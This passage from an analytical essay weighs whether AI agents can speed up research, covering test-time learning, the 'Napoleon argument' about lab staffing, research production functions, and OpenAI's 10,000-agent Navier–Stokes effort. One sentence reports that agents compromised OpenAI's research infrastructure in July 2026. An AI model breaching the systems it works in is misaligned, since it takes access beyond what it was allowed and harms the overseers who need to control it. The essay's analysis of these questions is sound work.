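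It provides no evidence that human input fell, however, because there was none during the run to reduce. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the researchers write that they "never intervened on the optimization process", whereas the team behind an earlier system, AlphaEvolve, had suggested mathematical methods to it. People described the problem and wrote the scoring program beforehand. The record-setting function has 30,000 pieces, compared with 1,319 in the previous record, and nobody had to specify or inspect the extra pieces. Human effort was O(1), as Liang expects when a machine can check the whole objective. The scoring program made this possible, and would have done so even if the model had learned nothing.

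The experts who reviewed the solutions raised points that the scores had missed. The organisers of the chip competition warned that the winning program's low-precision arithmetic could make full workloads numerically unstable. Eric Sun of MIT noted that better scores on the gene data may not lead to better biological insight. Liang argues that most goals involve preferences like these, which people discover only when they see a result, and that each preference is another decision to specify.

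#### When the score says less

TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve. If attempts can only pass or fail, and all the early ones fail, the model has nothing to learn from. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares several scoring rules for this kind of training on three tasks, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is the best human result. A yes-or-no rule for beating the starting solution led to an average of 0.21. A rule with four levels led to 0.29 with a fixed target and 1.03 with a target that changed during the run. Finer grading also needed a target at a useful level of difficulty.

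In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), which tests coding tasks where most attempts earn an informative score, the best results came after only one or two training steps. Those experiments used a simpler training method than TTT-Discover and 320 attempts instead of 25,600, so they do not contradict its results. But they make it doubtful that errors keep falling as a power of t on every kind of task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* also objects that TTT-Discover was not compared with untrained sampling using the same amount of computation. TTT-Discover gave the untrained model the same number of attempts, but training took extra computation.

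### Written notes in place of training

That extra computation may not be necessary. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced only the weight training in TTT-Discover, using written notes instead. The model regularly reviews its recent attempts and updates two files. One holds practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common error, and the other holds ideas that have raised a score. Before half of the new attempts, the model picks ideas from the second file and works out how to apply them to the solution it is about to revise.

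The notes gave better scores than weight training on all five mathematical problems tested, three of which appear in the table above. With gpt-oss-120b, the Erdős bound fell to 0.380862 and the first autocorrelation bound to 1.502745. With a smaller model, the notes cut computation by 83 to 85 per cent and running time by about half. Combining notes with weight training did worse than notes alone on both problems where the researchers tried it. The margins are small, though, and the scores for weight training come from the original papers rather than from new runs. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) instead trains only a small model, which proposes changes for a larger one to carry out.

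So a system can learn during a task without changing its weights, and the fixed weights of most agents don't rule this out. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that changing the weights could let a model form new abstractions. New abstractions may matter on some problems, but the ones Liu and colleagues chose may mostly reward combining known methods in new ways.

The study does not show that errors fell over the run. Models with notes wrote more working programs than models with neither notes nor training, but those figures are averages over all 50 steps. The study also tracks the best score found so far, which can't fall even if later programs fail.

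### Continual learning in a changing workplace

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience while retaining what was useful before. Research on it comes closer to testing ordinary work, where an agent usually has no scoring program to consult 25,600 times. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes format, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

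To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each agent with and without its memory of earlier problems and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent. The best system gained 25.4 per cent. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no memory system beyond the full history of its work. Dedicated memory systems mostly did worse. The most expensive of them cost $63 a run, compared with $30 for the best system, and gained 8.6 per cent. Agents often drew a wrong conclusion early and kept to it despite feedback.

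In sales forecasting, the best system's scores had risen by the third problem and then held steady, which looks more like errors dropping quickly to a floor than a long power-law decline. On the software, poker and epidemiology problems, it hardly learned. The sequences contain only tens of problems, the models date from early 2026, and the study did not train the models' weights.

The database questions come closest to measuring ν, because each exploratory query looks up something the agent could not work out from what it knew. If the agent had to ask a colleague instead of the database, fewer queries would mean less human work. However, the best system often scored zero on these questions without memory, and much of its gain came from that rather than from a steady fall in queries.

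*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on longer professional assignments, each with five levels. Agents must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels build on their earlier work. The best system cleared 47.7 per cent of levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. These results are close to what we would expect from an agent whose chance of passing stayed at 75 per cent for every level, which would clear about 46 per cent of levels and finish all five in about 24 per cent of tasks. The agents may still have learned if the levels became harder at about the same rate as they improved.

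The three studies with the most detailed results measured the following:

| Study | Final or overall score | Errors over the course of the run | Human input over the course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Yes, for equal numbers of attempts | Yes, scores rose over 50 rounds | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, for equal numbers of attempts | Only as an average | No |
| Asawa and colleagues | Yes, with and without memory | Yes, problem by problem | No |

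Liang's statement could therefore still be true if it refers to human input, but it is false if it means that no system improves during a task. Firms could test the narrower claim by recording when agents ask people for help. In a job of 10,000 decisions, the second half would contain about 500 requests if ν stayed at 0.1, about 59 if it fell as 1/√t, and probably one or none if it fell as 1/t.

### Skills trained in advance

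AI laboratories have mostly tried to reduce ν before a job begins. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes an industry of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or do financial modeling in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work is not close.

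Such training itself amortises the cost of learning, because the laboratory pays once for a skill that every copy of the model then has. Suppose that training a model to use a spreadsheet program costs $1 million, and that an agent could otherwise learn the program on each job for $10. The training would pay for itself after 100,000 jobs, which a popular model could reach quickly.

Patel considers the obvious reply to the dilemma, that even if a model could learn well on the job, training it once might be more efficient than teaching it again for every user. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but answers that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company or situation. A biologist told Patel about examining slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do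 that. Patel argues that it would not be worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

The reply does weaken Patel's inference from what laboratories do, because laboratories would have reason to train common skills in advance whether or not their models could learn on the job. Patel also points out that an automated AI researcher would not need PowerPoint skills, and concludes that laboratories which train models in such skills must expect them to remain poor at learning. But a company with customers today might train those skills to sell a better product.

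Patel's argument is stronger for local skills. Asawa and colleagues designed their problems around conventions that a model could not have learned in training, and the best system captured only a quarter of the possible gain. TTT-Discover, at $500 a run, doesn't remove this difficulty, because the biologist has no program that can score the answers. A person would have to do the work of labeling the slides.

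Training in advance lowers ν by the same amount throughout a task, which reduces the coefficient. Learning on the job lowers ν further as the work goes on, and only this can reduce the exponent for specification within a single task.

In the same essay, Patel expected a laboratory to release an early form of continual learning in 2026 and human-level learning to take another five to ten years, but by November 2026 Patel was forecasting much faster progress overall. Copies of a model could also pool what they learn on different jobs. Patel expects diminishing returns from this, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less. The gains may follow a power law in the number of copies at work.

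This resembles the decline in ν over a series of similar tasks, but copies working at the same time can't learn from one another until they share their results. If a thousand agents start similar billing systems on the same morning, they may all ask the same question about tax, whereas only the first would have to ask if they worked one after another.

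## The argument from how laboratories staff their research

Liang supports the claim about amortisation with one outside argument, calling it the "Napoleon argument" and crediting it to Dwarkesh Patel. The argument is that if parallel work helped, AI laboratories would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems.

### Where the argument comes from

Liang cites Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), an essay written as a debate between two invented characters about whether models will keep improving as they grow. The characters argue about shortages of training text, the quality of benchmarks and primate brains. Neither the debate nor the footnotes mention Napoleon or discuss how laboratories assign their staff.

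Patel made the argument in the April 2025 podcast *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, speaking to the blogger Scott Alexander and to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project. The two had just published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed up progress. Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding progress back. Friends at the laboratories had told Patel that all the algorithmic breakthroughs came from a core team of perhaps 20 to 30 people working on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Patel argued that if more people were so valuable, Google would move its best staff from across the company onto pre-training, and OpenAI would hire every Harvard mathematics PhD and train them in six months. Patel also cited the old saying that Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers,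 and said that ten Napoleons would still not be worth 400,000.

Patel acknowledged that laboratories were hiring, and argued only that something else, probably computing power, limited progress more than the number of researchers did. Liang made the stronger claim that insight is "fundamentally serial" and that adding agents therefore does not help produce it.

### From small teams to copies of a model

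Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. If many more researchers would greatly speed up work on a laboratory's hardest problems, the laboratory would put them there.
2. Laboratories keep the teams on these problems small.
3. Therefore, many more researchers would not greatly speed up the work.
4. Copies of an AI model are like additional researchers.
5. Therefore, many more copies would not greatly speed up the work either.

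The evidence that teams are small is second-hand, dates from early 2025 and covers only the core team. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a much longer process, in which people also write evaluations, build the software for large tests, catch bugs during training and merge successful ideas into the main model. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest, so a core team of 30 may depend on hundreds of other people.

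Even if the teams are as small as Patel heard, laboratories may want more researchers and be unable to find them. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts the pay of the most sought-after researchers at over $30 million a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. A company that pays this much for one more person evidently thinks that extra researchers are useful but that very few people are good enough.

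Talent is only one of the limits on hiring, and the limits don't all apply to copies of a model.

| Limit | When a laboratory hires people | When it runs more copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Few people can choose good experiments | Copying is easy, but every copy has the same weaknesses |
| Training time | Each newcomer needs months to learn the laboratory's methods | One round of training serves every copy |
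| Secrecy | Each newcomer could take those methods to a competitor | Copies do not change employers, but they can breach security |
| Coordination | More people spend more time keeping their work consistent | The same problem arises, though training may reduce it |
| Computing power | More people share the same chips | The copies also need chips to run on |

The time needed to train new staff is a large part of why OpenAI could not simply hire a few thousand mathematicians, and with agents that limit almost disappears. It is less clear whether security also stops being a limit. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training models and restored it with tighter restrictions, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

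Coordination still adds overhead, as Mieczkowski and colleagues found with small teams of agents. On the podcast, Patel compared a society of AI researchers to early humans, who took a very long time to develop institutions such as the joint-stock company. Alexander replied that companies will train AI systems directly to cooperate. By September 2026, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents, could describe the trade-off from experience in his interview with Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026). He said that several agents use computing power less efficiently than one, because no single agent has all the context, but they can finish work that would keep one agent busy for years. He added that there is little good science on how this inefficiency grows in very large teams.

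Computing power is the tightest limit on what copies can add, which is why the Napoleon comparison fits. A second commander adds little to an army that already has one, but ten armies could each use a Napoleon. For AI researchers, the army is mostly the computing power available for experiments, so a laboratory that multiplies its researchers without adding chips gains little from the extra ones.

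### The reply on the podcast

Kokotajlo accepted the argument. The forecast behind *AI 2027* already assumed "massive diminishing returns" to more minds working in parallel, so it did not depend on numbers alone. Kokotajlo listed four inputs to AI research: the number of researchers, how fast each one thinks, computing power for experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). With hundreds of thousands of agents, a laboratory would have all the researchers it could use, and progress would depend on the other three inputs.

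In the scenario, AI researchers think 20 times faster than people at first and eventually 90 times faster, after which further speed hardly helps. Kokotajlo estimated that algorithms would improve about five times faster if AI systems could do all the coding, and about 25 times faster if they could do all the research. These figures rest mostly on judgement. Since December 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* has carried a notice that it relies substantially on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

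Liang also accepts that faster thought could make progress very rapid in calendar time. A system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of serial insight in less than four days. The two accounts are therefore closer on the value of parallel copies and faster thought than they seem from the Napoleon argument.

But faster thought does not make experiments finish sooner. If a researcher spends a week thinking and then a week waiting for an experiment, thinking 100 times faster shortens the cycle from 14 days to just over seven. Any further gain has to come from needing fewer experiments, which is why taste matters so much to Kokotajlo's forecast. Patel asked for a historical case in which one input grew enormously, the others did not, and progress still took off. Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machinery and buildings multiplied much faster than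 people, but said he was improvising.

### How progress grows with the number of researchers

Economists describe diminishing returns to parallel research with a research production function. In its simplest form,

rate of progress = k × L^λ

where L is the number of researchers, k is a constant, and λ (lambda) shows how well additional researchers combine. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

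Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing in this respect. A chair manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many chairs, because it can repeat the same process. But if two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is nearly worthless.

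| λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times the progress | 16 times | 250 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 178 times | 31,600 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

A value of 0.4 is at the pessimistic end of the range forecasters use. At that value, a thousand times more researchers make progress 16 times faster, which is far less than proportional but would still fit 16 years of progress into one. Each researcher adds only 1.6 per cent as much as before, so the expansion makes sense only if researchers are cheap, which may be true of copies of a model but is certainly not true of people.

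The formula also suggests that diminishing returns can't be the whole reason for small teams. At λ = 0.4, a laboratory that expanded its core pre-training team from 30 people to 3,000 would make progress about six times faster. At $1 million a year each, the additional people would cost about $3 billion a year. For a company that already spends billions on chips, that would probably be a bargain if it could find enough people as good as the first 30 and give them enough computing power. Since laboratories keep these teams small, either they can't meet those conditions or λ is even lower for this kind of work.

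Nobody has measured λ well for AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technology in general, sets λ at 0.75 and separates thinking from the physical inputs to research. Since about 70 per cent of American research spending goes on labour, it gives thinking an exponent of 0.7 in total research input. If thinking grows but the physical inputs don't, the two exponents multiply to give 0.525, and a thousand times more thinking yields about 38 times the progress instead of 178. λ could also change. Trammell argues that models of technological progress have left out the ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Better ways of organising agents would improve that ability and so raise λ.

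A low λ does not rule out accelerating progress. Let A be the level of the technology, and suppose that each further improvement gets harder to find, so that

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If better software allows the same chips to run proportionally more AI researchers, L grows with A and the growth rate becomes k × A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. At λ = 0.4, it would speed up with β = 0.3 and slow down with β = 0.5. The ratio λ/β, often written r, therefore matters more than λ alone.

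*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Whitfill of about 0.95 for OpenAI, just under the threshold of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds estimates on both sides of the threshold, with very large uncertainty. The data are crude. For language models, one measure of research effort was the number of published papers on language processing, although leading laboratories publish little of their work.

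### Whether labour can replace computing power

So far, additional researchers have not needed additional chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with another. The table shows how much total research input grows when labour increases a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. The calculation uses the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights, and leaves out the penalty from λ.

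| σ | Relation between labour and computing power | Growth in research input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Easily replace each other | 266-fold |
| 1 | Partly replace each other | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Mostly need each other | 2-fold |
| Near 0 | Needed in fixed proportions | None |

When σ is below 1, the total has a ceiling, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers could at most double it.

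Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ at AI laboratories, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power replace each other easily. The other model accounts for the growing computing power that frontier experiments need as AI models get larger, and it puts σ close to zero. We can't tell from the data which is right, partly because figures for research computing power and wages are incomplete. A laboratory can make a lot of progress by adding agents if small experiments are enough to find improvements, but the extra agents will mostly wait for chips if only experiments near full scale are informative.

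Agents also use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three separate possible bottlenecks in computing power: running agents, running their experiments and training the next model. A laboratory with a fixed supply of computing power has to divide it among all three, so each extra copy of an agent leaves less for testing the ideas that copy produces.

Two models from October 2026 distinguish having more AI researchers from having better ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. That share plays much the same role as Liang's novel fraction. While it stays fixed, additional AI labour helps only up to a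 limit, which a more capable model raises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. In its scenario, moving from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts makes research ten times faster on the same chips, a gain that would otherwise require a hundred times as many chips. Both the square root and the factor of ten are assumptions.

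### Why the argument does not concern amortisation

Liang writes that the Napoleon argument reinforces the claim that experience only moves the novelty boundary. But a firm can benefit from experience without parallel work. A single agent that builds fifty billing systems one after another can reuse everything it learned from the earlier ones, and λ doesn't affect how much effort this saves. Conversely, a thousand agents without shared memory might divide a job perfectly and learn nothing from it.

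If parallel work were useless, amortisation would matter more. The firm would have to do its jobs in sequence, so each job could draw on all the earlier ones.

Small research teams may even be evidence of how valuable experience is. Google can't usefully move thousands of engineers onto pre-training partly because the existing team has learned from many earlier training runs, and newcomers would need a long time to catch up. This would make the staffing pattern an example of amortisation. It doesn't show whether experience lowers the scaling exponent, so it neither supports nor undermines Liang's claim about it.

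The argument provides some evidence on the narrower question of whether many agents working at once can settle novel decisions sooner than one agent can. However, the evidence concerns people in 2025, whose numbers were limited by several things that don't limit software.

### What laboratories did with agents in 2026

Since then, laboratories have begun to add a great deal of parallel labour by using agents. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. At the start of the summer, the top tenth had used about $1,000 each a day, according to Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. These figures are based on the prices outside customers would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

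Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. Growth continued into the autumn. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) describes the recent trend in the value of the agents' work, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily use of up to $23,000.

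This spending is evidence that extra agents help, if small teams were evidence that extra people would not, but neither inference is very strong. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and sells the agents its researchers use, so it has reasons to encourage heavy use before the results justify the spending. The spending is also very uneven, with a more than tenfold gap between typical and heavy users, and Fortune (2026) suggests that only a few people have become comfortable directing many agents. People's skill at directing agents may currently limit how many they use.

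The agents' work is more informative than their cost. OpenAI found that agents were used mainly to write code in January, and that their use for technical help and monitoring training runs had grown noticeably by August. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text they produced. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

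Liang would predict roughly this division of labour, in which agents take over familiar work and people still choose the direction. But agents have also reduced one of the demands that researchers make on one another. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them because agents had become good at solving such problems. In Liang's model of teams, by contrast, combining people's work takes more effort as agents increase their output.

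The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as measures like this one. As agents take over more tasks, the speed of research will increasingly depend on computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate.

### Patel's change of view

In November 2026, Patel abandoned the forecast that the Napoleon argument had supported. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to fit so much progress into a single year that it matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

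Some of the reasons come from the laboratories, including OpenAI's figures and METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research now moves, but mathematics seems to have mattered more. Two years earlier, Patel had asked why models that had read almost everything could not connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. By the autumn of 2026, models were doing this constantly in mathematics, and a team of 10,000 agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem. In the interview with Brown, Patel was surprised that so many agents could work in parallel without a larger penalty.

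Patel argues that AI research suits this kind of work even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new theory more than a long list of proved conjectures. Laboratories mainly want training recipes that work, even if nobody understands why. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

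Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. They already knew that its central mechanism, attention, could relate distant parts of a text and allow models to be trained in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, agents that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. This directly challenges Liang's claim that parallel agents can't speed up work on new architectures. But the invention looks easier in hindsight than it was, because a team in 2015 would not have known which of many promising combinations to test, and each test would have needed a training run.

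One objection in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) came from a reader who uses AI at work every day and had seen nothing like the progress described. Patel largely agreed, saying that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and learn poorly on the job. But the forecast requires them to be good only at AI research, which would then produce systems with broader abilities.

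Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure before agents can improve it, and that turning a vague aim into a measure agents can't cheat is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Since general improvements should show up on many such tests at once, cheating on one would not be enough. That is a reasonable answer for broad progress, but people still have to choose the tests and notice problems that a good score doesn't reveal, which are novel decisions in Liang's sense.

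Wu also argued that progress depends on data, which someone has to create. Patel responded with a study, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, and AI researchers can work on both without expertise in other fields. Agents that automate AI research could therefore take over much of the work on data too.

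Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest where ideas have to be tested. A computer can check a proof without experiments, but a laboratory has to train a model to confirm that a new training recipe is better. If results from small models reliably carry over to large ones, thousands of agents can test ideas in parallel at modest cost, as Whitfill and Wu's baseline model would allow. If they often don't, the number of large training runs a laboratory can afford will limit its progress, however many agents it employs.

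## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

One premise of the Napoleon argument is that laboratories have not found it worthwhile to put thousands of parallel workers on their hardest problems. In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they solved it in less than four days. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

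### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. They treat a fluid as continuous, although real fluids consist of molecules. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the friction within a fluid, tends to prevent this by smoothing out motion. Since no real fluid can move infinitely fast, a singularity would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

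The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. According to statements A and B, flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. According to statements C and D, a flow can break down, and an outside force is allowed as long as it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thread, spinning faster as it shrinks, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

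The outside force may look like an easy way to get infinite speed. For a fluid of constant density, the equations say that

force = acceleration + momentum transfer + pressure gradient − viscous friction

so anyone can write down a flow and calculate a force that would produce it. But if the speed becomes infinite, the terms on the right normally do too, and the force is then not smooth. The agents had to find a flow in which these terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth. Their proof does not show whether a fluid can break down when nothing pushes on it.

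### How OpenAI ran the search

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August, and considers it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it later used to check the proof. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They set the new model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message others in their own group. The researchers assigned some groups to prove that flows stay smooth (statements A and B) and others to look for a breakdown (C and D).

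The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even without an outside force. This surprised the researchers, who then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They later switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

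| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents proved | Breakdown without an outside force | Breakdown with a smooth outside force |
| Agents in the successful group | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Time | About 50 hours | About 88 hours from the first launch |
| Messages | Not reported | 2.7 million |
| Output tokens | Not reported | About 130 billion |

On average, each of the 10,000 agents wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they must have done most of their work alone. The full group probably did not work for the whole 88 hours. If the Euler agents started no earlier than the others, their result arrived at least 50 hours in, which left at most about 38 hours for the concentrated effort.

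Findings passed between groups only with people's help. After some time, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and write them into new prompts. The group that solved the problem had received such prompts.

People chose the problems, assigned the statements, picked out Navier–Stokes, moved the agents, replaced the model, encouraged different approaches and decided when to share results. OpenAI has not reported how many people did this or how many hours they spent. These are few decisions for a search of this size, but several required what Kokotajlo calls research taste. Some also had to wait for earlier results, since nobody could shift resources in response to the Euler result until it existed.

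Once the agents had an argument, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. The length of that statement doesn't depend on the length of the proof, so people have hardly any more work to do to establish that a longer proof is correct.

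### Earlier ideas and the dispute over credit

The agents did not have to invent the general approach. Most mathematicians in the field had been simulating flows on computers and then accounting for every possible error. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead developed a method that needs no computer. It combines an infinite sequence of flows without singularities into one that has a singularity. By 2023, they had used it to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations with an outside force, but the force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine, making the force smooth was the remaining hurdle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

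Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were taking the same approach. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had worked with AI models, including OpenAI's, for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI later realised that the rumour that had prompted its own effort was about their work.

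Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their progress, and has asked whether drafts they had put into Codex helped to train its model. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products improved its models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company's Euler proof used totally different methods from theirs, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appear to be different. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force,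 and does not intend to claim the prize.

Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour probably saved its researchers some work, because it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind and that an expensive attempt might therefore succeed. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that some software has a flaw can be enough for someone else's agents to find it.

According to Quanta Magazine, when Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results in September, they also believed they had a breakdown for a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem but had not yet verified it. They and OpenAI used different models to prove different results, so the two efforts are not a fair comparison of a small team with a large one.

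### What the number of agents contributed

OpenAI has not reported how a smaller group, or one agent working much longer, would have done on the same problem with the same model. Its groups varied in size, but they also had different statements to prove and different prompts. It is therefore unclear how much using 10,000 agents helped.

This run was also unusual because the model was stronger than any that OpenAI had released, a computer could check the answer, and mathematicians had already found a promising method. The Euler result is evidence that the model deserves much of the credit, because about a hundredth as many agents were enough to settle another famous question.

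Measuring the gain from spending more requires results at several budgets, and a single success provides a result at only one. If an attempt can only succeed or fail, the natural measure is the probability of success at each budget. OpenAI has published a curve of these probabilities for an earlier result, on the Erdős unit-distance problem in geometry. To produce one for Navier–Stokes, it would have to repeat the search several times at each of several sizes. Bubeck put the computing cost of the original search at several million dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

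A curve for people would also be useful. Agents often seem to make most of their gains in the first part of a budget, while people keep improving as they spend more time. Comparing the two curves would show the largest budget at which agents still do at least as well as people, and so when it makes sense to switch from agents to people. On the Navier–Stokes problem, which people had failed to solve for decades, agents were still making progress at a budget of millions of dollars.

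#### Speed

The clearest benefit of using many agents is speed. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total a century of agent time. Patel estimates that a person thinking full time would take about 4,000 years to produce 130 billion tokens.

A single agent might have needed far fewer tokens. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) summarises an analysis by Toby Ord in which four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, but could theoretically reach it in half the time. Ord found that using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. The table applies these rates to the Navier–Stokes run, treating all 10,000 agents as if they had worked for the full 88 hours.

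| Agents | Time needed if ten times the agents do 3 times as much | Time needed if they do 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 100 | 33 days | 3 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 6 years |

By this calculation, one agent would have used 1 to 6 per cent as much agent time as the 10,000 did. OpenAI would have spent the rest to finish sooner, which could still be worthwhile in a race with other mathematicians. But the calculation extrapolates from a result for small teams to 10,000 agents. It also assumes that a lone agent could keep making progress for months or years, though it might get stuck.

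### Experiments with different numbers of agents

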